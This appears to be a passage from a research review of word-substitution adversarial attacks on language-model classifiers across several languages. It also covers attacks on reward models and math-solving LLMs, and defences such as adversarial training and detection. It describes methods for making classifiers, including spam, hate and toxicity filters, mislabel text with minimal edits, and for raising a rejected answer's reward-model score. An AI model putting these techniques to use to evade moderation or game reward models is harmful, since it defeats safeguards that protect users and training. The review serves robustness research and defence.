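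For each syllable or word i, TSTricker finds the candidate that most lowers the target's probability for its predicted label. Call this drop ΔPᵢ*. It also puts an unknown symbol in place of the unit and records that drop as Sᵢ. The order of replacement depends on both:

Hᵢ = ( exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ) ) × ΔPᵢ*

Suppose that hiding syllable A lowers the probability by 0.6, but replacing it with its best candidate lowers it by only 0.1. For syllable B, hiding lowers the probability by 0.1 and the best candidate lowers it by 0.3. The scores are in the ratio e^0.6 × 0.1 to e^0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.18 to 0.33, so TSTricker replaces B first. BERT-Attack would start with A, although A has no good candidate. TSTricker needs many queries to compute these scores, up to 1 + 16 + 16 × 50 = 817 for a 16-syllable title before the first replacement.

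TSTricker then makes the replacements in order until the label changes. The published algorithm has no limit on the number of changes and no similarity filter.

The baseline, TSAttacker, comes from *Pay Attention to the Robustness of Chinese Minority Language Models!* (Cao, Dawa and colleagues, 2023) and uses fixed embeddings of 7,652 syllables. It accepts a replacement if the angle between the two syllables' vectors is at most 45 degrees. The target models were Tibetan-BERT and three sizes of CINO, a multilingual model that covers Tibetan and other minority languages of China. Each group of three figures in the table gives the results for TSAttacker, syllable TSTricker and word TSTricker, in that order. "Letters changed" is the smallest number of single-letter edits that turns the original text into the altered one.

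| Target | News titles: predictions changed | News titles: letters changed | Sentiment: predictions changed | Sentiment: letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan-BERT | 80.9% / 99.7% / 99.6% | 5.2 / 4.1 / 10.2 | 68.1% / 97.4% / 93.9% | 7.7 / 5.5 / 17.0 |
| CINO small | 74.0% / 99.9% / 98.1% | 5.6 / 5.9 / 13.0 | 66.4% / 97.8% / 94.7% | 7.5 / 6.2 / 14.2 |
| CINO base | 76.1% / 99.9% / 99.4% | 5.1 / 5.3 / 13.0 | 63.8% / 98.7% / 90.6% | 8.1 / 9.2 / 16.5 |
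| CINO large | 74.9% / 99.8% / 98.2% | 5.3 / 5.7 / 12.3 | 65.7% / 95.2% / 95.6% | 7.3 / 6.9 / 16.8 |

These percentages include texts that the classifier had already mislabelled, so they are not attack success rates in the usual sense. The drop in accuracy, on the other hand, understates the attack's effect. On news titles, the syllable attack lowered CINO base's accuracy by 54.1 points, from 67.3% to 13.2%. But it changed the prediction for all but about one of the 927 titles, including practically every title that the classifier had first labelled correctly. Almost all of the remaining 13.2% must therefore be titles that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right after it.

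The effect is even stronger with two labels. If every prediction flips, a classifier with accuracy a ends at 1 − a, so its accuracy falls by 2a − 1. A classifier that starts at 74% would lose only 48 points, and a weaker one would lose less. On sentiment, Tibetan-BERT lost 30.8 points to the syllable attack and CINO large lost 50.6, but the attack changed a slightly larger share of Tibetan-BERT's predictions, so its smaller loss doesn't mean it is more robust.

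Looser limits on candidates may explain TSTricker's lead over TSAttacker as much as its use of context does. TSTricker can choose from up to 50 candidates, whereas TSAttacker can use only those within 45 degrees of the original. When Cao, Dawa and colleagues widened the angle to 60 degrees, TSAttacker succeeded more often.

### Why the smaller unit did better

Syllable and word replacement are about equally effective on Tibetan news titles, each lowering Tibetan-BERT's accuracy by 51 points. But word replacement changed about 10 letters per title, compared with about four for syllable replacement, in titles that average 64 letters. In a later comparison by the same group, the embedding similarity between original and altered titles was 0.89 for word replacement and 0.96 for syllable replacement. Some of that gap must come from word replacement changing more of the text.

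Cao and colleagues also report that native speakers found the meaning unchanged in the published examples of syllable replacement, but changed in the examples of word replacement. Both kinds of replacement targeted the same words, "traveling" in a news title and "cute" in a social media post. The difference may arise because a new syllable inside a longer word looks like a spelling mistake that readers can correct, while a new word replaces the old meaning. Chinese readers similarly treat sound-alike characters as mistakes they can correct.

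The Tibetan result seems to contradict the Chinese experiment by Li, Shao and colleagues, in which judges preferred pieces to characters. But those judges rated fluency and checked the label, while the Tibetan speakers judged meaning, and only for a handful of examples. The Tibetan word version also depends on a segmentation program, which the Chinese piece attack does not need. Because the two versions of TSTricker also use different generators, the Tibetan comparison isolates the effect of the unit no better than the Chinese one did.

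The results give little support to the idea that a target is harder to fool when the replacements come from the model it was built on. Tibetan-BERT supplies the syllables and is also one of the targets, yet the syllable attack changed fewer letters against it than against any CINO model. On news titles, the word attack also changed the fewest letters against Tibetan-BERT, so this classifier may be easier to fool in general. On sentiment, however, the word attack changed the most letters against Tibetan-BERT and the syllable attack changed the fewest. If anything, this suggests that a target is more sensitive to candidates that match its own tokens.

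### Which Tibetan texts people accepted

Cao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts*, had people select the texts for AdvTS, the first Tibetan robustness benchmark. They attacked Tibetan-BERT classifiers with TSAttacker, TSTricker and TSCheater, a newer attack that replaces syllables with visually similar ones. They dropped every text whose edit distance exceeded 10% of its length. Three annotators then scored each remaining text from 1 to 5, and the benchmark included only texts that all three scored 4 or 5.

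Few of TSTricker's texts remain in AdvTS. They make up 30 of its 345 news titles and 19 of its 248 sentiment texts, about 8% overall. Most of the dataset's other texts contain look-alike syllables.

These counts show which attack supplied the benchmark, but not what share of each attack's texts the annotators accepted, because the number of texts they saw is missing. TSTricker's acceptance rate would be 75% if they saw 40 of its titles, but 5% if they saw 600. One can still estimate the yield of the whole process. Each of TSTricker's two versions changed the prediction for more than 920 titles, so if all the titles from even one version entered the screening, about 3% ended up in the benchmark.

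The length rule probably removed many word replacements before anyone read them, however well they kept the meaning. The average title has 64 letters, so the limit is about six edits. Word replacement averaged ten edits, and syllable replacement averaged four.

The scoring guidelines also suit look-alikes better than synonyms. A text should get a 1 if the changes significantly alter its appearance or meaning, and a 5 if the reader can't find a change in appearance or if the meaning is unaltered. A perfect synonym with entirely different letters therefore qualifies for both a 1 and a 5, while a good look-alike qualifies only for a 5.

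Still, few automatically altered texts are usable in English either. AdvGLUE, which presents an English benchmark, reports that about 90% of them either changed the meaning or divided the annotators, and Cao and colleagues reached the same conclusion for Tibetan.

The accepted texts also fool other classifiers to some extent. The three CINO models, which were not used to generate the texts, averaged 56% to 57% accuracy on AdvTS. On the ordinary test sets, CINO base and CINO large averaged 71% and 73%.

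### Arabic synonyms that change the label

Arabic separates words with spaces, but one written word can contain what English expresses in several. For example, وبيته means "and his house". A generator that fills one mask with one token can replace such a word only if its vocabulary contains a suitable replacement as a single token. Otherwise, like a character-based model in Chinese, it needs more than one token to produce the replacement.

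*Arabic Synonym BERT-based Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (Alshahrani, Alshahrani and colleagues, 2024) used AraBERT, a BERT model trained on Arabic, to generate replacement words. The attack ranks words as TextFooler does, takes 50 candidates for each, and applies a part-of-speech check and a minimum sentence similarity of 0.80. It targeted a different version of AraBERT, a CNN and an LSTM. Each attack covered 1,000 hotel reviews in four categories, mostly in Modern Standard Arabic, and 1,000 dialect posts labelled positive, neutral or negative.

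| Target | Hotel reviews: success | Hotel reviews: score before / after | Dialect posts: success | Dialect posts: score before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 50% | 32.1 / 32.1 | 30% | 45.2 / 39.3 |
| LSTM | 51% | 34.8 / 33.9 | 25% | 47.5 / 41.7 |
| AraBERT | 51% | 88.6 / 73.9 | 26% | 90.6 / 63.6 |

The scores that Alshahrani and colleagues call accuracy are averages of the probabilities that the models output. The CNN labelled 75% of its hotel test reviews correctly, so its score of 32.1 is clearly not accuracy. Alshahrani and colleagues conclude from the falling scores that AraBERT is the most vulnerable target. The success rates don't support this, since they are almost the same for all three targets. AraBERT's score had further to fall because AraBERT gave higher probabilities before the attack. The success rates also give no evidence that sharing its origin with the generator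 protects AraBERT.

The paper also tests transfer, in which texts altered to fool one model are given to another. In all 12 comparisons, the accuracy on the original texts and the accuracy on the altered texts add up to almost exactly 100%. Two separately measured accuracies would not do this by chance, so the method of calculation probably ties them together. The finding that AraBERT is the most vulnerable to transferred texts depends on these questionable figures.

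Four native speakers, two with degrees in Arabic, rated 150 altered hotel reviews. For grammar, the altered reviews scored 94.5% to 98% as high as the originals. For similarity of meaning, they averaged 86.5% to 88.5% of the maximum, or roughly 4.4 out of 5. That is far above the 3.28 that TextFooler received in English, but the raters judged how similar the texts were, a kind of question that Morris and colleagues considered too lenient.

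The raters did not choose a label, so their ratings don't show whether a replacement changed the correct one. In one published example, the attack replaces "Good" at the start of a review with "Excellent", and the classifier correctly moves the review from the category Good to the category Excellent. In another, a dialect post, the condolence "May God have mercy on Nadine" becomes "May God protect Nadine", and the label changes from negative to positive. The two sentences differ by one word and would look similar to a rater, but only the first suggests that Nadine has died.

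### Five Arabic models and their very different losses

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested three Arabic models (AraBERT, MARBERT and CAMeLBERT) and two multilingual models (mBERT and XLM-T) on tweets labelled positive or negative. AraBERT again generated the replacements. The attack started with the words that contributed most to the prediction according to SHAP, a method that divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input.

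The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points for this attack and three others. The diacritic attack adds vowel marks, which Arabic writers usually leave out. The conjunction attack replaces connecting words with similar ones, and the paraphrase attack rewrites the whole sentence.

| Target | Accuracy before attack | Masked model | Diacritics | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
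| AraBERT | 94% | 13 | 92 | 58 | 80 |
| MARBERT | 99% | 39 | 5 | 1.5 | 85 |
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 24.3 | 80 | 21.5 | 73 |
| mBERT | 87% | 39.2 | 42 | 4 | 59 |
| XLM-T | 94% | 44 | 29 | 39 | 83 |

AraBERT's performance drops the least under the masked-model attack but the most under the attacks that use diacritics and conjunctions, so it is not a robust classifier in general. It seems to resist the replacement words that AraBERT itself proposes. This fits the suspicion in the English studies that an attack is weaker when the model proposing the words shares parameters with the classifier, and it is perhaps the most suggestive evidence on that question.

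But the attack also changed much less of the text when AraBERT was the target. Alajmi and colleagues measure change in single-character edits, and the rate was lowest for AraBERT, followed by CAMeLBERT (64%), mBERT (69%), MARBERT (81%) and XLM-T (82%). The accuracy losses rise in nearly the same order, so AraBERT may have kept its accuracy because its test texts stayed closer to the originals. Generating the candidates with MARBERT instead would separate the two explanations. If shared parameters are the cause, MARBERT should become the hardest target and AraBERT should lose its advantage.

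Changing an average of 82% of the text leaves little of the original, so a classifier that then changes its answer has not necessarily made a mistake. The paper's own example changes far less. It takes the proverb "A friend is the one who comforts you in times of hardship" and replaces "friend" with "companion" and "hardship" with "adversity", which changes five of 29 characters, or 17%.

The similarity scores do not settle the matter. Alajmi and colleagues turn the angle between two sentence vectors into a score:

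similarity = 1 − arccos(cos θ) / π

On this scale, vectors at right angles, which are treated as unrelated, score 0.5. The 61% reported for AraBERT's altered texts corresponds to a cosine of only about 0.34. Alshahrani and colleagues required 0.80, though with a different encoder.

The diacritic attack is better evidence of weakness in these classifiers. It lowered AraBERT's accuracy from 94% to 2% with a change rate of 15%, without changing any letters. The original tweets had no diacritics, so the classifiers were fine-tuned without them. The attack can still change meaning, because the same letters can form different words with different vowel marks. MARBERT's accuracy fell by only five points, which may be related to its training on a large, noisy collection of tweets.

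Paraphrasing caused the largest average loss, 76 points, but these results are hard to believe. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 28%, whereas random guessing would get about half of the paraphrases right if the two labels are about equally common. All five models received the same paraphrases, so the attack did not select the ones that fooled each model. Either the paraphrases often reversed the sentiment, which is possible because they came from a model for summarising text, or there was a scoring error.

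### The same attacks in five languages

The studies so far adapt an attack to one language at a time. In *A Generative Adversarial Attack for Multilingual Text Classifiers*, Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks in English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic. They made multilingual versions of BAE and CLARE, called mBAE and mCLARE, by using multilingual BERT as the generator and a multilingual sentence encoder for the similarity filter. They also removed the rules about function words and parts of speech, which depend on the language. The target was a multilingual DistilBERT, and the texts were product reviews and tweets of at most 32 tokens. Only the tweets included Arabic.

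An attack counted as a validated success if it changed the label and the altered text passed three automatic checks, for similarity to the original, fluency and staying in the same language. Roth and colleagues varied the number of queries from 16 to 4,096. mBAE did better with few queries and mCLARE with many, although each mCLARE query took about ten times as long.

Both were baselines for a new attack, a paraphrasing model that the researchers trained with full access to the target. The new attack needs only 32 queries. In many of the tests, at least one of the baselines did better, but only after at least 512 queries.

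Results were fairly similar across the four European languages. The baselines did worse in German, partly because the German texts were shorter, so replacing one token lowered the fluency score more. In Arabic, all the attacks did poorly, including the paraphrasing model.

Roth and colleagues suggest several reasons. Arabic words take many forms, and Arabic grammar differs from that of the other four languages. Multilingual BERT was trained on less Arabic and performs worse on it than AraBERT. Its tokenizer also creates redundant Arabic tokens. For example, Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so the same noun can have separate vocabulary entries with and without it. Roth and colleagues recommend using a dedicated Arabic model and a program that splits off such prefixes.

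The checks may be another reason. The fluency threshold was the same in every language, and the scores came from a multilingual model. If that model predicts ordinary Arabic less well than ordinary English, good Arabic replacements will fail more often. This would also explain why the paraphrasing model did poorly even though it did not use multilingual BERT to generate text. The scores of unaltered texts in each language would show whether the threshold was fair.

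The checks used in the other languages accepted changes in meaning, as they did in the English studies. A French review says a new battery is "barely" better than the old one. mBAE changed this to an ungrammatical phrase that says it is "really good better", and the label went from negative to positive, with a similarity score of 0.99. In English, mCLARE changed "I love that it keeps the wine cold" to "I not love that it keeps the wine cold", with a score of 0.96. Both would count as validated successes, although a reader would agree with the classifier's new label.

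### Bangla, Korean and other languages

*destroR* (Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers, using five models and four datasets. BAE had a success rate of 54.2%. Both BAE and TextFooler were stronger than three attacks that the researchers designed to preserve meaning. One of those three also uses a masked language model, XLM-RoBERTa, to generate replacements, but it can change at most 20% of the tokens and must keep sentence similarity at 0.7 or higher. As in English, stricter rules seem to make masked-model attacks much less successful.

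In their example of that attack, the classifier rated a sentence positive with only 53% confidence, and one replacement changed the rating to neutral, with 52%. A prediction this uncertain could change after almost any edit, so a successful attack can mean little.

MuRIL, which covers many Indian languages, was much more robust than the models dedicated to Bangla. In the Arabic study, however, masked-model replacements hurt the two multilingual models most. Training on one language therefore doesn't reliably make a classifier weaker or stronger.

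For other languages, researchers have mostly focused on the features of each script. *Are Language Models Agnostic to Linguistically Grounded Perturbations?* (2024) covers 12 Indic languages from three families. In its Hindi example, replacing one letter in the word for "useless" with a look-alike makes a model misclassify the text with high confidence. *Don't be a Fool* (2024) attacks Korean detectors of offensive language. Korean letters combine into syllable blocks, so an attacker can change a whole block or just part of one, as people already do to get insults past filters.

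Liu, Cai and Qi similarly argue from their work on Chinese that each language needs its own replacement methods. Japanese would be a useful test for masked models because, like Chinese, it has no spaces between words, but Roth and colleagues left out both languages.

*Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) tests general-purpose models rather than fine-tuned classifiers. It uses a separate BERT for each language to replace words in XNLI, a multilingual set of natural language inference questions. The replacements made Gemini 1.5 Flash less accurate in every language tested. But the software, nlpaug, normally picks words at random rather than searching for the replacement that harms the target most, so the test is closer to adding noise than to BERT-Attack. Changing a word in an inference question can also change the correct answer, as BERT-Attack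 often did in English.

### Why the languages can't be ranked

These success rates measure different things, so they can't be used to rank Tibetan classifiers as the weakest and Arabic ones as the strongest.

| Source | Language | Generator predicts | Similarity check | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Cai and Qi | Chinese | Multilingual pieces | 0.9, multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder | A correct prediction changes |
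| Cao and colleagues | Tibetan | Syllables or words | None | Any prediction changes |
| Alshahrani and colleagues | Arabic | Words and parts of words | 0.80, multilingual MPNet | A label changes, as a share of all sampled texts |
| Roth and colleagues | Five languages | Words and parts of words | 0.6, BERTScore, after the attack | The label changes and the text passes three checks |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Bangla | Multilingual pieces | 0.7, LaBSE | A correct prediction changes |

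The row for Bangla describes the researchers' own masked-model attack, not BAE.

A similarity threshold of 0.9 with one encoder is not necessarily stricter than 0.7 with another, because their scores are on different scales. Even a single encoder may give higher scores in a language that made up less of its training data, if it distinguishes sentences less well there. To make the thresholds comparable, researchers would have to set them using human ratings in each language, as Morris and colleagues did in English.

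Results are also hard to compare when papers count changes in different units. TSAttacker changed an average of 1.64 syllables per news title in its own paper and 5.06 letters in the TSTricker paper, though the target and the texts were the same. Perturbation rates in Chinese characters, Tibetan letters and English words are no easier to compare. A limit of one changed word allows far more change in Arabic, where a word may include a conjunction and a pronoun.

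Tokenizers affect the attack as well as the measurements, because good replacements are harder to produce in a language where the tokenizer splits most words into pieces. A multilingual model can therefore generate good replacements in English and poor ones in Arabic, and the lower success rate in Arabic would then not be evidence that the classifier is more robust in that language.

The datasets differ in subject, length and number of labels. A fairer test is possible because the Tibetan sentiment texts are translations of 10,000 sentences from two public Chinese datasets, one of Weibo posts and one of reviews. Researchers could attack the same sentences in both languages, with the same rules and definition of success, and have native speakers of each language rate the results. Translated Tibetan may read less naturally than original Tibetan, so the raters would need to see the unaltered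 sentences too. Researchers could also compare a small and a large prediction unit in each language, which would show whether Tibetan readers prefer the smaller unit or whether the two studies' results differ only because their questions did.

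## Do these attacks still work on current models, and do defences stop them?

Masked-model replacements still fool fine-tuned BERT classifiers and somewhat larger models that score texts. It is less clear whether they fool general-purpose models such as GPT-4o, because tests on those models either combine replacement words from several sources or don't use a masked language model. Adversarial training makes attacks harder, but most still succeed. Detectors do well in English tests, but the attacks in those tests don't use a masked language model.

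### One changed word in a mathematics problem

*MSCR* (2025) introduced an attack that changes one word of a mathematics problem to make a large language model answer wrongly. Its candidate replacements for each word are up to ten tokens whose vectors in the target model are close to the word's, up to five WordNet synonyms, and every token that BERT gives a probability above 0.1 when the word is masked. At most nine tokens can exceed 0.1 at one position, so the BERT list is usually much shorter than CLARE's.

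The attack tries the candidates one at a time and stops at the first wrong answer. Another language model, Qwen3-Max-Preview, then checks that the answer is wrong. The test questions came from GSM8K, a set of basic word problems, and the harder MATH500. The researchers attacked 12 open models directly, then gave OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o the questions altered to fool Gemma 3 27B.

| Model | GSM8K: accuracy before / after | MATH500: accuracy before / after |
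|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 94.4% / 75.6% | 93.0% / 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 93.7% / 68.2% | 92.8% / 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.1% / 57.5% | 81.2% / 63.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 94.1% / 54.8% | 83.2% / 61.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 85.9% / 36.0% | 76.2% / 49.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9% / 65.4% | 57.6% / 45.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.0% / 47.7% | 30.6% / 6.6% |
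| Gemma 3 27B | 98.1% / 77.8% | 92.0% / 75.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 97.7% / 75.5% | 89.8% / 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94.5% / 63.8% | 81.4% / 56.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.7% / 59.7% | 68.3% / 39.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.8% / 53.1% | 47.0% / 11.6% |
| o3 | 97.4% / 81.5% | 98.2% / 91.4% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% / 79.1% | 76.0% / 68.2% |

The paper has no separate results for the three sources, so these losses don't show how well BERT's suggestions work. Many of the published examples probably came from the token vectors, where variants of the same word lie close together. One example changes "Carla" to "carla", another puts an underscore before "to", and a third turns "less than" into "less Ethan".

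Some edits change the correct answer. In one problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase its value "by 150%". The house is then worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. The attack changed "by" to "to", which makes the house worth $120,000 and gives Josh a loss of $10,000. Gemma 3 27B answered $65,000, which is wrong for both versions. However, a model that correctly reported the loss would also have failed to match the original answer.

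Chance could explain a large part of the losses on the open models. The researchers ran them at a temperature of 0.6, a setting that makes a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p each time, and the attack makes m attempts with harmless edits, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

1 − pᵐ

A 35-word question with three candidates per word allows about 100 attempts. Even if the model has a 99.8% chance of answering correctly each time (p = 0.998), the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 18%, close to the largest DeepSeek model's drop in accuracy on GSM8K. Asking the unaltered question the same number of times would show how much of that drop comes from the changed wording, but *MSCR* includes no such control.

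The tests on o3 and GPT-4o avoid this problem because the attack didn't make repeated attempts on those models, but their results are hard to interpret. The attack made Gemma 3 27B fail on about 20% of the GSM8K questions. If the rest of the test was unaltered, o3 must have failed on nearly four in five of the altered questions to lose 15.9 points. That would be surprising for edits as small as a lower-case letter. If the test contained only altered questions, a fair comparison would need o3's original score on those questions, which may be harder than average.

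### Models that score texts

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, measured masked-model replacements separately. They attacked a retriever, which finds passages that match a search query; a reranker, which sorts those passages; and a reward model, which scores chatbot answers and helps train chatbots. The attack edits an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, or a rejected answer until it scores higher than the preferred one.

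The attack took its replacements from ModernBERT, a more recent masked language model. The researchers compared this attack with HotFlip, a white-box method that uses the target's gradient to choose tokens. At each step, the attack tested 256 versions of the text and kept the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The table gives the success rate and the average number of steps, counting failed attacks as 512 steps.

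| Target | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever (BERT-base) | 100% / 16 | 100% / 34 |
| Reranker (Qwen3 0.6B) | 97.9% / 62 | 93.8% / 88 |
| Reward model (Llama 3.2 3B) | 95.3% / 94 | 99.3% / 49 |

Masked-model swaps need only the target's score, yet against the reward model they took about half as many steps as gradient-guided swaps. They still required more than 12,000 scores (49 steps with 256 versions each), while BERT-Attack needed a few hundred queries for a film review.

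Tamber and colleagues also judged the masked-model texts much more readable than the gradient-guided ones, based on their own reading of the examples rather than collected ratings. In one example, the search query asks whether caffeine is a narcotic and the passage is about trees. After 113 masked-model swaps, the second half of the passage describes rats that crave coffee, mostly in ordinary English phrases that make little sense together. The gradient-guided version needed only 40 swaps but contains strings of unrelated words, such as "elusive roots handcuffs the beat".

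This attack is less constrained than one on a classifier, because the edited text doesn't have to keep its original meaning. A passage that now mentions coffee may be slightly more relevant to the query than one about trees. The high success rates therefore don't show that a few meaning-preserving replacements would fool the same models.

The researchers also attacked three Skywork reward models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, so a larger model is not automatically more robust. All these models are small compared with the leading chatbots.

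### Rewrites by a large language model

An attacker can also ask a large language model to write the altered text. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called Dynamic Deceptor, which uses the same model for several steps. The model first explains why the target would label a text as, say, spam. It then turns the explanation into instructions for a rewrite, follows them, and scores how similar the new text is to the original on a scale from 1 to 10. If the target's label doesn't change or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, for up to eight rounds. The attacker needs only the target's label, as in the hard-label setting.

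The targets were GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which classified the texts from a written instruction without fine-tuning. In the main test, each model attacked itself.

| Texts | Success against GPT-4o | Success against Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SMS spam | 51.5% | 63.5% |
| Other spam | 47.4% | 61.3% |
| Hateful or offensive tweets | 96.8% | 98.9% |
| Toxic comments | 75.0% | 86.0% |
| False political claims | 65.5% | 100% |

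Many of these successes are doubtful because the rewrite removes what made the label correct. Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewritten tweets and comments are less aggressive. In one tweet, the attack replaced an insult with "this person". It also changed "is responsible for" to "supported" in a false claim about a congressman and a federal loan guarantee to a failed solar company. The rewritten claim could be true, so a fact-checker might well label it differently. The researchers did not ask people to label the rewritten texts.

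The rewrites also fooled other classifiers, which the researchers take as a sign of a strong attack. On hateful tweets, the rewrites succeeded every time. This could equally mean that they had changed the meaning, because any good classifier should give a new label to a tweet that is no longer hateful.

A large language model could improve masked-model attacks by catching some of the antonyms that the usual filters miss, although it would have to check every candidate. The Universal Sentence Encoder, which BAE uses as a filter, gave a similarity score of 0.82 to two sentences that call a project "a complete success" and "a complete failure". This would pass BAE's threshold of 0.8. GPT-4o gave the same pair 1 out of 10. The choice of model matters, since Llama 3 70B gave high scores to some rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

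Sultana and colleagues did not compare their attack with BERT-Attack or any other masked-model attack. They argue that such attacks depend on probabilities that modern large language models do not provide. Their closest comparison is PromptAttack, a 2023 method in which a language model follows fixed instructions to add typing errors, swap synonyms or paraphrase a text. It succeeded on at most 1.15% of texts in any test. Unguided edits seem to do little against these models, but BERT-Attack could succeed more often because it searches for the most damaging replacements.

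### BERT is still a common target

Researchers still attack BERT itself. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a masked language model to propose replacements that work against a particular classifier. They started with BERT and changed only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. During training, the model proposed tokens at random positions and received a reward equal to the drop in the classifier's probability for the correct label, so it gradually became more likely to propose tokens that had caused large drops.

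The attack then changes at most three tokens and considers 40 candidates for each. On one part of MNLI, the natural language inference dataset, it lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy to 0.9%. Without the extra training, the same generator lowered it to 3.0%, and the paper lists 7.9% for BERT-Attack and 9.6% for TextFooler. The trained generator changed 3.2% of the tokens, compared with 8.8% for BERT-Attack. The figure for BERT-Attack matches the one in its 2020 paper, so the attacks may not have been run against exactly the same classifier.

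Chen and colleagues designed a second reward for preserving meaning but gave it no weight in the final version, and they set no rule for grammar. In one example, the attack replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", and the classifier's output changed from "entailment" to "neutral". The result shows that changing a few tokens can still defeat a BERT classifier, but this generator has learned to find tokens that cause errors, which are not necessarily natural words.

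*Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that nine large language models, including o3-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, were on average worse at recognising toxic Chinese texts after the texts were altered.

None of these studies tests word replacement on the strongest models of late 2026. Their results for o3, GPT-4o and Llama 3 may not apply to newer models, which may be better at working out what a damaged sentence meant. A direct test would give a current model the same classification tasks, take all candidate replacement words from a masked language model, and run the unaltered texts as many times as the altered ones.

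### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers add altered texts to the training data with their original labels and train the classifier again. Researchers have tried this against masked-model attacks in three languages:

| Language and target | Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, BERT on MNLI | Attacked accuracy under BERT-Attack | 7.9% | 23.1% |
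| Chinese, BERT on shopping reviews | Success rate of Liu, Cai and Qi's combined attack | 87.5% | 60.3% |
| Arabic, XLM-T on tweets | Accuracy under the masked-model attack | 50% | 78% |

The Arabic figures are calculated from the test by Alajmi and colleagues, in which XLM-T lost 44 points and regained 28 after training. This is the largest recovery, almost two-thirds of the loss. In English, the trained classifier still misclassified more than three-quarters of the altered texts. The Chinese attack mixed masked-model candidates with typos and dictionary words, so its result doesn't show which kind of replacement the classifier learned to resist.

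All three tests appear to have used the same kind of attack for training and for testing. This is the easiest case for the defence, because a real attacker can choose a method the developers did not expect.

Training on altered texts can also make a classifier worse if the alterations change the correct label. If an attack replaces "good" with "bad" and the developer keeps the label "positive", the classifier learns to ignore the word that should decide its answer. Its attacked accuracy then rises even though it classifies reviews less well. This is a concern for MNLI, where BERT-Attack often changed the correct answer, and for the Arabic tweets, where the attack on XLM-T changed most of the text. Developers could avoid some of this by having people check the labels before training.

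The study of text-scoring models tested training against an attack that the models had not seen. Tamber and colleagues trained on simple character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, inserted sentences and small shifts in the token vectors, but not on masked-model swaps. The masked-model attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time, though it needed more steps:

| Target | Success before / after training | Average steps before / after training |
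|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% / 100% | 34 / 44 |
| Reranker | 93.8% / 92.4% | 88 / 116 |
| Reward model | 99.3% / 97.0% | 49 / 83 |

The training had little effect on ordinary performance. The retriever and reranker improved slightly, and the reward model lost 0.4 points.

The number of attempts an attacker gets matters when judging such results. In a separate test with simple edits, Tamber and colleagues found that their trained retriever looked much more robust when the attack was allowed few attempts than when it was allowed many. The English and Chinese improvements may likewise be smaller against an attacker who tries more candidates. A defence that forces attackers to make more attempts can still be useful, for example on a website that limits how many messages each user can send.

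### Detection by masking and refilling

A detector leaves the classifier as it is and tries to recognise altered texts. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, introduced MLMD, which uses a masked language model for defence. It checks a text of n words in four steps:

1. It masks one word at a time, which produces n masked texts.
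2. For each masked text, RoBERTa proposes its three most probable fillings, which produces 3n complete texts.
3. The target classifier labels all of them.
4. MLMD calculates the share that keep the label of the text it is checking. If the share is below a threshold, it treats the text as adversarial.

With F for the classifier, x for the text and uᵢⱼ for the version with filling j at word i, the share is

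S(x) = (1 / 3n) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[F(uᵢⱼ) = F(x)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ.

The invented review from the first section shows why this can work. The attack changed it to "A quaint picture with a thin plot", which the classifier labelled negative. MLMD would produce 21 versions of this altered text. When it masks "picture", RoBERTa may well fill the gap with "film" and "movie", and both return the label to positive. If two fillings for "quaint" do the same, 17 of the 21 versions keep the negative label and S is about 0.81, whereas S is close to 1 for most normal texts.

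Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that adversarial texts lie away from the region of normal language and that the masked language model moves them back. A simpler explanation also fits, which is that an attack usually stops as soon as the label changes, so the text is only just misclassified and almost any change to an important word can reverse the decision. On news texts that TextFooler had altered to fool BERT, MLMD's accuracy was 98.3%, and it was still 96.1% when the researchers left the masks unfilled. Hiding words therefore accounted for most of the accuracy, and refilling them with the masked language model added 2.2 percentage points.

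The researchers tested MLMD on three English datasets and four kinds of classifier. The attacks were TextFooler, PWWS and two that misspell words, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. Each test had 500 normal and 500 altered texts. With BERT as the target, MLMD correctly identified 93.8% to 98.3% of the news texts and 93.4% to 95.5% of the IMDB reviews as normal or altered. On single sentences from film reviews, its accuracy against TextFooler was lower, between 83.2% and 90.1% depending on the target classifier.

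Short reviews are probably harder for MLMD because one word often decides the sentiment. If MLMD masks "charming" in a normal review, RoBERTa may replace it with "dull" or "boring", and the classifier will correctly change its label. MLMD could then wrongly flag the review as adversarial.

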